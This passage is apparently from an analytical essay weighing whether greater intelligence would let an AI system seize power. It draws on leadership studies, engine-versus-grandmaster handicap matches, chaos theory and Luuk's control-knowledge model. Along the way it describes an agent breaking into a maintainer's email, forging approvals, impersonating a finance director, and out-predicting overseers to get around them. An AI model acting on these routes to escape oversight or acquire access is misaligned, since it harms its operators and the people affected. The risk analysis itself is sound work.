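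The median head of a large company, one with assets of at least $1.3 billion, was in the top 17% of the population in cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. For every head of a large company, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of these traits than the median head but did not run a large company in the seven years studied. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

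The same data show that intelligence has a strong effect on a man's chances of running a large company. About 17% of the heads of large companies came from the top 4% in cognitive ability, so a man in that group was about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. Nearly all the men in that group still didn't get one, because there are very few such jobs. Patel suggests that extreme power, such as Stalin's, may be even less correlated with abstract intelligence than with height. Among Swedish executives, who have far less power than Stalin had, cognitive ability was a better predictor than height, and noncognitive ability was better than either.

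Another possible explanation from Knüpfer and his colleagues, reported by Science Norway, is that many of the smartest people may not want the job. If so, the data understate how much intelligence would help someone determined to gain power. But founders, who presumably wanted to run a company and had to build one first, scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower on the traits than executives of companies outside family control.

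Politicians show a similar pattern. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same military tests to study Swedish local politicians and members of parliament. The politicians scored higher than the population on both the cognitive test and the rating of leadership ability. They also did better than their brothers, so family background cannot be the whole explanation. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes elected representatives' advantage in intelligence as a slightly shifted curve rather than a radical difference (Grace, 2022, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*). Because Sweden is a stable democracy, its data cannot show what helps people seize power by force.

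### When a leader is too clever for the group

Being much more intelligent than one's colleagues may even be a handicap. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared the IQ scores of 379 middle managers in 30 countries with ratings of their leadership by subordinates, peers and bosses. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. According to *The Psychologist*, the decline was statistically significant above 128. The cleverest managers used effective leadership styles less often, though they did not use harmful ones more.

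Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985 from a simple model. A leader influences people who are less intelligent but can still follow what the leader proposes, and faces challenges from people who are more intelligent. Suppose that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation above them. For a leader z standard deviations above the group's average, influence is then

[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)],

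where Φ(z) is the share of a normally distributed group that falls below z. The first bracket is the share that can follow, and the second is the share that might challenge. The difference is largest at z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.19, which puts the best leader about 18 IQ points above the group's average. For these managers, whose subordinates probably averaged about 106, the model predicted a peak at 124. That is statistically indistinguishable from the 120 that the study found.

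A superintelligence might still be good at leading people. The model assumes that leaders talk at their own level. Antonakis and colleagues note that if leaders could simplify their message and everyone accepted it, comprehension would stop mattering and more intelligence would always help, though by less and less. Language models routinely rewrite explanations for different readers. The study also measured how managers came across, which may differ from what they achieved. Earlier research on American presidents linked intellectual brilliance to better performance in office but narrower election victories.

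### Outside the human range

Studies of people compare minds that are fairly similar, so they can make intelligence look less important than it is. Antonakis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' measured intelligence and how others judged them. At that strength, intelligence accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. But a correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ, as well as on how much each point of intelligence helps. If power rises by b for each unit of intelligence, intelligence has a standard deviation of σ, and everything else that affects power has a standard deviation of s, then the correlation is

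r = bσ / √(b²σ² + s²).

If r starts at 0.17 and the spread of intelligence becomes ten times as large, with b and s unchanged, the correlation rises to about 0.87. A weak link among people is therefore compatible with an overwhelming advantage for something far outside the human range. The calculation assumes that each extra point of intelligence helps as much as the last. Nobody knows whether that is true, and it isn't true of the managers' ratings.

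Grace rejects the idea that people differ too little in intelligence for its effects to be visible. She notes that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, and she puts the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random at perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. The human range is thus a large part of the whole range up to the best human level. Yet people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, by the estimates she cites. She also compares species, noting that elephants do not rule gnats despite being more intelligent.

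Humans have far more power than other animals, which Grace attributes to the discoveries humans share and accumulate. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence. This is a strong argument against expecting much from one brilliant mind on its own, but language models differ from Alice because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at using humanity's stock of information.

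### Chess with a handicap

Chess can help measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. Engines have been much stronger than the best people for years, so they sometimes play with a handicap, such as starting without a pawn or a knight. Engines have still won matches with small handicaps. In 2007 Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5.5–2.5 while starting each game a pawn down, and in 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, 2.5–1.5 in a match with several small handicaps. With the larger handicap of a missing knight, Komodo lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020.

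The Elo scale allows a rough estimate of what the knight was worth. A player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. Without a handicap, Komodo was about 1,000 points stronger than Smerdon, which implies a score of 99.7%. With the handicap, it scored one point out of six, which is what the formula gives for a player about 280 points weaker than Smerdon. So the missing knight cost it nearly 1,300 points. (Six games are few, and ratings for engines and people are not strictly comparable.)

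Later engines did better with a handicap. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so in a losing position it has little reason to choose a move that a person would find confusing. The developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero made versions that account for human mistakes and keep the position complicated. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, and many amateurs after starting without a queen, although strong grandmasters can usually beat them when they start without a queen. Much of the improvement came from predicting the opponent's play better, and predicting its overseers' behavior better would also help an AI system trying to get around them.

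Greater skill cannot always overcome a large disadvantage. A chess engine that starts without its queen will lose, however strong it is, unless its opponent makes mistakes. The opponent can avoid most mistakes by trading pieces whenever it is safe, even without understanding what the engine is doing. A finance director follows a similarly simple rule by telephoning the supplier before approving any change of bank details.

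Chess leaves out much of what could help either side in a contest over control between people and an AI system. The players take turns, so thinking faster doesn't allow more moves, and both can see the whole board. An engine cannot copy itself, bribe anyone or persuade its opponent to give up an advantage. The people in these matches play alone and cannot stop the game, take back a move or ask for advice. The matches therefore show that a large enough advantage in resources can beat much greater skill under fixed rules, but not how large that advantage would have to be if one side could change the rules.

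Chess may also exaggerate the advantage in skill. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, separates tasks where people are limited by how much they can compute, like chess, from tasks with an intrinsic limit, like writing, and tasks where people lack knowledge, like medical research. He thinks most tasks are not like chess. The reply to the essay objects that speed isn't what limits proving theorems or predicting protein structures, yet AI has found new results in the first and overtaken people in the second. The Riemann hypothesis has since strengthened the point about theorems.

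Grace argues that an advanced AI agent should be compared with a person who has the best available AI and other tools, since those tools narrow the gap. The history of chess is evidence against relying on this for long. *AI is not normal technology* recalls that Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer after the computer Deep Blue defeated him in 1997, and that by about 2013 the human no longer added anything. In a contest over control, however, the person doesn't need to improve the engine's play, as long as the engine works for her. A grandmaster with an extra knight, advised by an engine she could trust, would have little to fear from another engine, so a lot depends on whether people can trust the AI systems that advise them.

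### Groups and copies

A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so comparing a single system with a person may be a mistake. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training takes C operations and each copy needs r operations a second, the same amount of computation can run C / (r × 31.5 million) copies for a year, where 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. For example, if C is 10³⁰ and r is 10¹⁴, this gives about 317 million copies.

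Karnofsky's estimate is about thinking, not access. If the wholesaler ran a thousand copies of its agent on the same mailbox and the same payment account, they could write far more emails but would share one payment limit. The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that N copies each estimate whether a bank will fall for a trick, and that any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging

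N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ at 0.1, even a million copies are worth no more than ten independent advisers. The limit applies to pooling judgements and not to dividing up work, so a million copies could still search a million programs for security flaws.

Patel also thinks that groups matter more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with its prosperity. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, since smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can build complicated things together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The comparison between nations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because national IQ figures are often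 based on poor samples. Prosperity also improves schooling and health, which raise test scores, so some of the causation probably runs the other way.

If Patel is right about groups, AI could gain a great deal of power without any single system being exceptionally good at scheming. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. A reader who replied to his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum finds this less reassuring than Patel does. People have to combine a physicist's understanding, a politician's feel for people and a general's authority, and often fail. Thousands of copies of one model could have the physicist's and the politician's abilities at once and cooperate closely. They would still need to be given the general's authority or take it.

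Grace's doubts apply mainly to small numbers of systems. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Whether one slightly superhuman system could invent decisive weapons depends on how it compares with the whole project, not with one person. Grace allows an exception for tasks that depend on the few most capable people, such as hard mathematics, where the first system to surpass the best person also surpasses everybody else. The recent proofs fit this exception well.

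Grace also accepts that the number of AI systems could change the result. She thinks AI systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. So her disagreement with Karnofsky is mostly about how much AI thinking there will be and how much of it will serve the systems' own aims. If copies of an AI system do the work their owners ask for, the owners get the income. Grace adds that corporations already pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, but people have kept the resulting problems within bounds.

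### Whether capability can acquire everything else

All of this evidence concerns what capability achieves with a given amount of resources. Someone who believes intelligence brings power could accept most of it and reply that the amount can change. Grace distinguishes two claims about how this happens. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even greater share of it later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will tend to gain a greater share, even if someone else starts with more of everything else. She knows of no good reason to believe either.

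A smarter side that starts with fewer resources than its rival will eventually catch up if its resources keep growing faster, but this can take more than a century. If the rival starts with R times the resources and the smarter side's grow faster by g a year, catching up takes ln(R)/g years. When R is a million, an advantage of 10 percentage points a year closes the gap in about 138 years, while a system that doubled its resources relative to its rival's every month would need only about 20 months. The formula assumes that the side with more resources never uses them to stop the other from growing.

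Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares make the strongest case that capability wins anyway, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. Since steering is already close to power, the argument has to avoid assuming what it is meant to prove. It can do so in this form:

1. A sufficiently capable system is better than people at every skill used to gain resources, including earning money, persuading people, breaking into computers and doing research.
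2. It starts with at least a little access, such as an internet connection or somebody to talk to.
3. From there, it can acquire whatever else it needs before people stop it.
4. Once it has everything it needs, it can prevail over people who oppose it.
5. So a sufficiently capable system can prevail over people, however little it has at the start.

Whether an AI system could gain power and whether it would try are partly separate questions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the common idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it. But he also proves that it is not always possible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a larger mailbox and a higher payment limit help with different things. The idea is a better guide to behaviour when an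 agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Grace adds that difficulty matters too. Taking over the universe might help her find romance, but it would be so hard that the plan isn't worth considering. If a system were capable enough to gain power easily, more goals would give it a reason to do so, so evidence about what a system could acquire is also some evidence about what it would try to acquire.

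Most of the argument is hard to dispute. The premise about skills is nearly the definition of a superintelligence, and companies already give AI systems some access because they would be of little use without it. The premise that a system with everything it needs can prevail is close to true by definition. The premise that a system can acquire whatever it lacks before people stop it is much weaker. The GitHub case supports this premise a little, because the agent started with the ability to post in public and got into the maintainer's email. The matches between engines and grandmasters show what happens when the premise is false, because the rules don't let an engine replace its missing knight.

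The premise that intelligence brings power fails only if limits on knowledge, physical means, access or institutional authority leave an AI system with no way to get something it needs. Lacking hands is not such a limit if the system can pay someone who has them, and neither is lacking a bank password if it can persuade a clerk to use his. The limit must also hold against a system much more capable than today's. An experiment that takes six months may do so if even the best reasoner cannot work out the result beforehand. But a delay defeats the premise only if people use the time to find out what the system is doing and stop it.

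## Knowledge, experiments and time as limits on intelligence

Some people expect AI to become much more intelligent than humans but doubt that it could take over the world. In *2023*, an essay on AI policy published in 2026, Dean Ball says he strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade. He thinks a hostile one would still fail to eradicate or enslave humanity, even if nobody had built safeguards against it. His main reason is that it would lack knowledge that intelligence can't supply.

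### Ball's argument

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. A more intelligent mind finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds them sooner. The definition doesn't mention achieving goals, so it leaves open how much power intelligence brings. His argument against a takeover is roughly:

1. Intelligence is not knowledge, and nobody can work out most interesting facts from first principles.
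2. Nobody can predict some processes faster than they unfold.
3. Much knowledge is secret, or so spread out over an organisation that no single person has it.
4. Taking over the world takes many steps, which require such knowledge and predictions as well as capital and ways past human oversight.
5. So an attempted takeover would very probably fail at some step.

Ball says Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he is, but would do worse on a biology exam. He also doubts that a baby with a future IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would invent all of modern science. This is convincing about the baby, who is in the same position as Grace's genius in the Stone Age. But an AI model trained on what people have written lacks only what nobody has discovered yet and what people have kept to themselves.

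Ball argues that some processes can't be predicted, and gives the example of a dry planet that is about to get rain. He thinks that even a superintelligent AI with a map of the planet would have to wait to find out exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that no calculation can find the outcome faster than the process itself produces it. According to Ball, it can arise in any complex system, including cells and economies, which is why scientists run experiments and entrepreneurs start companies instead of relying on reasoning alone.

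His example of hidden knowledge comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of the company's knowledge. Nobody could write down other parts of it, because they consist of what thousands of employees do together, and no single employee knows it all.

Ball's confidence comes from the combination of obstacles, not any single one. If a takeover needs ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of success, the whole plan works only 11% of the time. But this assumes that the AI system gets one attempt at each step. If it has three independent ways of taking each step, the chance per step rises to 99.2% and the chance for the whole plan to 92%. Failed attempts could alert people, so having three ways may help less than that, but we still need to know how many ways there are around each obstacle, as well as the number of steps, to judge whether a takeover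 would fail.

### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make a more precise argument about prediction, based on chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Every measurement has some error, so even a mind with unlimited computing power could predict such a system only for a limited time. Their standard example is the weather. They write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year.

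The exponential growth also means that better measurement helps only a little. If errors double every T days, a forecast that starts with an error of e stays useful until the error reaches some limit L, which takes

T × log₂(L/e) days.

In 1966, an early model of the atmosphere gave a doubling time of five days for forecast errors. At that rate, measuring ten times as precisely adds about 17 days to a useful forecast, and measuring a thousand times as precisely adds only about 50. Greater precision adds less time in the real atmosphere because very small errors grow faster than large ones, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. By one estimate, starting with a tenth of today's error would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

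Recent work with AI weather models has called the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts into question. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took the AI model GraphCast and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until they best matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the longest-running forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. The method requires data on the later weather, so nobody can use it for a real forecast yet. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at most, so much of the adjustment probably corrected for flaws in GraphCast.

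Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models of this kind don't have the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. A long forecast from such a model is therefore weak evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

The same study also shows that ignoring detail can improve forecasts. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version with one-hour steps, which tracks more of the fast changes, gives them for only 2.0 days. In a much simpler artificial system, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained some models on the complete data and others on only the slow, large-scale part. The models trained on the complete data had about seven times the error on the large scales.

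This weakens Ball's premise about processes that nobody can predict faster than they unfold. Coarse features of such processes are often easier to compute than the details, though he may well be right about the exact course of every river. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an AI weather model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial climate, then trained a second model on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. After adjustment to real conditions, the second model did about as well as the system that the European weather centre ECMWF uses for such forecasts. Heninger and Johnson also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details aren't, though they note that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Whether chaos would stop an AI system depends on whether its plan requires predicting the details.

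### Steering what one cannot predict

An agent that can intervene may not need long forecasts. For example, people who want to know where a river will run in 50 years can dig a canal for it instead of trying to predict its course.

Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* concludes that there is a limit to how well any intelligence can play, because the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable as it bounces off round obstacles. Several readers disagreed, pointing out that expert players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. According to the writer Gwern, they can keep a ball in play for days. One commenter adds that fast corrections can replace prediction. For example, the hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple systems hold it in place by correcting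 it very quickly.

This is a good reply to the claim that an agent can't master a system it can't predict. But the pinball player needs the flippers, and the reactor's operators need magnets and sensors that work all the time. An agent that can send one email and then has to wait a week for an answer can't control a system this way. So if the reply is right, an agent is limited less by what it can predict and more by how often it can observe the system and act on it.

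Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, since a manipulator can't plan around a response they can't foresee. They say it is still unclear how much chaos in single neurons affects behavior. However large that effect is, human fraudsters succeed without foreseeing anyone's exact response. They write to many people, watch who answers, and adjust. The wholesaler's agent could do the same with its suppliers. Unpredictability would protect people better against plans that depend on a particular person doing a specific thing, such as the finance director approving a higher limit on a given day.

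### Better than people, not all-knowing

The most common reply to Ball is that an AI system only has to do better than the people who oppose it, not know everything. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a blog post replying to his essay, accepts that nobody can perfectly predict a chaotic process, but argues that people run companies and armies anyway. A reader's comment below Ball's essay makes a similar point about its examples. Mapping a planet's future rivers is far harder than running an economy or building the machines that make advanced chips, and people already do the last two.

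The reply is right about the standard, but that doesn't mean an AI system would meet it everywhere. Where people are already close to the limit of what is possible, greater intelligence brings little advantage. If nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, a superintelligence planning a battle a month away can't predict that day's weather any better than the opposing generals can.

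The blog post reports that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that nine TSMC engineers were caught in 2025 after taking over 1,000 photos of the company's process diagrams. An AI system could bribe or deceive insiders as human spies do. These cases show that secrets leak, but they are weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody has written down. A photo of a diagram doesn't show what the engineers do when the process goes wrong. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949, partly because it had to build the industry to make the nuclear material. It is also unclear why a takeover would require TSMC's know-how, as long as TSMC keeps selling chips.

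The post also imagines the world standing still for a day while 10,000 copies of an AI system, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, work in a data centre. They would do 100,000 days of thinking, or about 274 years. The post suggests they would find many discoveries already implicit in published research, because no human can read all of it. This is plausible, and it's a gap in Ball's argument, since Ball treats new knowledge mostly as a matter of new experiments. But one of the post's examples supports Ball. Drugs like Ozempic go back to diabetes research on lizard venom, and their effect on weight came as a complete surprise. Nobody could have given the drugs to patients and weighed them while the world stood still.

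Another reply to Ball's argument is that humans face the same obstacles. They too lack hidden knowledge, can't predict complex systems, need capital and face oversight from others. If those obstacles made an AI takeover nearly impossible, they would also make it nearly impossible for humans to cause their own extinction, and few people who worry about nuclear war or engineered diseases would accept that.

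Ball has a partial answer to this. A government that starts a nuclear war already has the weapons and the authority to use them, so it can skip most of the steps that he thinks would stop an AI system. People might also destroy themselves by accident, whereas a takeover has to be deliberate and successful, and whoever takes over has to keep things running afterwards. The reader who criticised Ball's examples agrees that AI systems unable to do all the work of an economy would have trouble sustaining themselves without people. That reader's criticism therefore weakens Ball's claim that AI couldn't wipe people out more than his claim that it couldn't rule them. Ball's answer also relies on AI systems having little access, but he imagines a future model so deeply embedded in infrastructure and large organisations that life without it would be hard to picture.

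### Luuk's formula

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has turned similar ideas into a mathematical model. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, writes an AI system's impact on the world as

IKC + KC + C.

I is intelligence, which Luuk measures by how many of a system's proposed hypotheses pass a test, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and computing budget. K is task-relevant knowledge that the system can act on. C is access, which Luuk calls control. Each runs from 0 to 1, and I = 1 represents a superintelligence, for which more intelligence would make no difference to the task.

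The first term represents discovery, which requires intelligence, knowledge and access. The second represents following known procedures, which requires knowledge and access but little intelligence. The last represents the impact of access alone, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits a dictatorship and does enormous harm without understanding economics or public health.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has I = 0.5, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1. Its impact is then 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.175. Doubling its intelligence to 1 increases its impact only to 0.2, while raising its access to 0.5 instead increases it to 0.875. Luuk concludes that governments and companies should worry more about access and knowledge than about intelligence.

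But the formula has this result built in. It equals C(1 + K + IK), and since K and IK can't exceed 1, intelligence and knowledge together can at most triple the impact of access alone. Increasing access can multiply the impact by any factor if access starts close enough to zero. If discovery were the only term, doubling intelligence would double the impact, just as doubling access would. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and not a calibrated law, so the figures of 0.2 and 0.875 aren't empirical measurements.

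The formula measures impact, which isn't the same as power. A script that deletes the company's records at random has a large impact but achieves nothing anyone intended. The term for access alone describes accidents well but not contests, in which a system has to overcome people who respond to what it does.

The formula also describes a single moment. People who think a capable agent can acquire everything else will say that a high I soon leads to a higher C. If the agent with I = 1 persuades the director to raise its access from 0.1 to 0.5, its impact rises from 0.2 to 1. Most of that increase appears in the formula as an effect of access, although the agent's intelligence caused it.

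According to Luuk, a fast catastrophe would require a superintelligent system to already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and then to quickly turn that knowledge into sufficient access and misuse that access. By "fast" he means between minutes and a couple of weeks, and by "slow" he means months to years. He thinks acquiring knowledge is the step most likely to fail when a plan needs new physical technology. If he is right, such a takeover would be slow, which is a weaker conclusion than Ball's claim that it would fail.

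### The search model

To estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk models research as a search through hypotheses. At each step, the agent chooses one to test. With probability b, its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise, it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the hypotheses is useful. Its chance of picking a useful hypothesis is therefore

b + (1 − b)r.

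If one in ten hypotheses is useful, a very capable agent with b = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of finding a useful one, and an ordinary agent with b = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the capable agent finds them about 4.8 times as fast. If only one in a hundred is useful, the speed-up is 8.3, and it approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 as useful hypotheses become rarer. Intelligence helps most when useful hypotheses are rare, but in this model the speed-up never exceeds the ratio of the two values of b.

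Experiments in automated laboratories give speed-ups of a similar size. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Brown, 2025) reviews studies in which an algorithm chose each next experiment, usually in the search for better materials. The median algorithm was six times as fast as the strategy it was compared with, and the advantage tended to grow with the number of things the researchers could vary. This fits Luuk's idea that better choices matter more in harder searches, but it doesn't confirm his ceiling, because these ordinary search algorithms are far from superintelligent.

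The ceiling of 9 depends on Luuk's choice of b = 0.1 for an ordinary agent. With 0.009, which he also tries, the ceiling becomes 100. A person's b may also fall as problems get harder. Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so their b on that problem may have been close to zero, and dividing by a number that small gives no useful ceiling.

Luuk then simulated the search, with 100 runs for each setting and level of intelligence. The agents start with either 70% or 10% of the relevant knowledge, and some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others. A test takes one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In two of the settings, the agent also has to wait for authorisation before ten important tests. The results below are the average times to make every useful discovery within reach:

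| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Very capable agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Speed-up, ordinary to very capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
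| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk claims that experiments limit any intelligence. His main support is that even an agent that chooses its tests perfectly needs 902 time units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. But this gap mostly follows from his assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. The agents typically confirm nine to twelve useful hypotheses, and each needs at least one test, so even an agent that chose perfectly could not finish much sooner.

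Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeover. Intelligence brings little advantage when the search is easy and a large one when it is hard, but hard searches in the physical world also require slow tests. The results can also be read less reassuringly, because harder problems would favour the very capable agent in a race against the ordinary one. Adding useless hypotheses more than quadruples the ordinary agent's time but raises the very capable agent's time only from 12.2 to 13.1.

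In the digital setting, authorisation delays cut the capable agent's speed-up over the ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8, but increase its lead from about 80 units of time to 94. Luuk writes that the delays slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. That is true of the ratio, since the capable agent takes almost five times as long as before and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long. But the delays add less time for the capable agent, 41 units compared with about 56 for the ordinary one. Similarly, if two drivers whose trips take one hour and nine hours each wait an hour at a border, the faster driver goes from being nine times as fast to five times as fast, but still arrives eight hours earlier.

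The delays give other people time to act. The capable agent needs 51.5 units instead of 10.5, and somebody could use the extra 41 to find out what it is doing. The model also assumes that the agent always waits, whereas a real agent might first try to forge an approval or talk an official into granting one early.

### How long an experiment has to take

Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's strongest assumption. A cleverer agent might find a quicker way to run the test. Suppose a project needs ten tests in a row and each takes 100 days, for a total of 1,000 days. If the agent first spends 200 days developing a method that takes ten days per test, it finishes in 300 days. Luuk replies that the new method needs testing too, and the 200 days include that work. He accepts that later tests could then be much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out.

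Running tests side by side also saves time. If only four of the ten tests have to follow one another, the project takes 400 days. Luuk points out that this can't shorten any single test and requires many laboratories, and therefore more access. People are already building such laboratories. Ball wants automated ones that could run thousands of experiments at once, which would shorten the delays that his argument against a takeover relies on.

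An experiment can also test more than one hypothesis at a time. If exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, testing them singly takes about 500 tests on average. If mixing the compounds doesn't hide the effect, an agent can test half of them together, keep whichever half contains the right one, and repeat until it finds the compound in ten tests. Luuk thinks more informative tests would add little, because his perfect chooser already needs close to the minimum number of tests. But that minimum follows from his rule that every useful hypothesis needs its own test.

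Some of this is starting to happen in practice. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) describes a method that lets an automated lab make decisions from measurements taken partway through an experiment, while the usual method uses only the final measurement. The lab can then drop a poor sample early instead of finishing its test. Experiments still take time, though. A study of a drug's effects on people over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

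Luuk's examples of slow research include toxicity tests, which take weeks to months, and clinical trials, which take years. Much of that time goes into checking that a drug is safe, and a system that didn't care about side effects could skip those checks. It would still have to find out whether its invention worked, so some delay would remain. That delay probably varies a lot between inventions, and neither Ball nor Luuk estimates it for any particular plan.

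### Digital work

Luuk acknowledges that the limit is weakest for plans that need no physical experiments. Digital tests run at computer speed, and an agent transferring money that fast, he says, might act before anyone could respond. He also accepts that a system may already know enough to do harm and need only access. The agent that broke into the GitHub maintainer's email, for example, made no scientific discovery.

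This exception covers much of what present models do best, because the quick checking that helps them at mathematics and programming also removes the delay that Ball and Luuk's arguments depend on. Those arguments give good reason to doubt that an AI system could invent a new physical technology in a week, but little reason to doubt that it could get into a badly guarded bank account. If the wholesaler's agent attempts an unauthorised payment, the result comes back almost at once, unless the bank holds the payment until somebody has phoned the director.

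## Whether an AI without a body can affect the physical world

A payment changes only some records at a bank, but it can put a lorry on the road by the next morning. People who think AI is harmless because it has no body tend to overlook effects of this kind. Their argument is usually:

1. An AI system has no actuators, which are devices that turn a signal into physical movement or change, such as motors, valves and robot arms.
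2. Physical effects need actuators.
3. So an AI system's effects stay on the screen.

An AI system without a body can affect the physical world if its output reaches a machine or a person who acts on it. However intelligent the system is, physical effects still require actuators, if human muscles count as actuators. Most models have none of their own. But this would prevent them from having physical effects only if they also couldn't set other people's machines or muscles in motion.

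There are at least five routes from a model's output to a physical change:

| Route | Example at the wholesaler | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own robot body | It steers a robot that moves pallets | A robot, and the skill to use it |
| Machines already on a network | It raises the temperature of the cold store | Permission, or a way around the lack of it |
| People it pays | It books a courier | Money, and a job the courier will accept |
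| People it persuades | It talks the warehouse manager into throwing out a good batch | The manager's trust |
| Decisions others act on | Its forecast says 400 crates, and a buyer orders 400 crates | A habit of following its forecasts |

Following a forecast differs from being persuaded, because a buyer who orders the forecast amount each week may have no opinion to change, whereas the manager has to change his mind about the batch. Only the robot gives the AI system anything like a body, so the argument that an AI needs a body to affect the physical world does not account for the other four routes.

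### The dictator comparison

*Memetic Judo #2*, an essay on how to answer the no-body argument, credits Karl von Wendt with a counterexample. If an AI could not significantly change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, who could not invade another country on his own. A dictator has a body, but he uses it for little except speaking, and he could give every order by telephone. The comparison is enough to refute the idea that words have no physical effects.

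A dictator's ability to command an army with words doesn't show that an AI system's words would have such effects. People obey a dictator's orders because they recognise his office. A general obeys partly because he expects his colonels to obey and the police to arrest him if he refuses. A deposed dictator has the same voice and mind as before, but the army ignores him. An AI system holds no office, so people have about as much reason to obey its orders as a stranger's.

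This reply is right about orders, but people also act for other reasons. A courier will work for a paying customer regardless of the customer's position. An agent that writes to the warehouse in the finance director's name can use her authority without having any of its own. An AI system without authority would therefore need a substitute, such as payment or impersonation, and these substitutes differ a lot in how much they can achieve.

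### Karnofsky's answer

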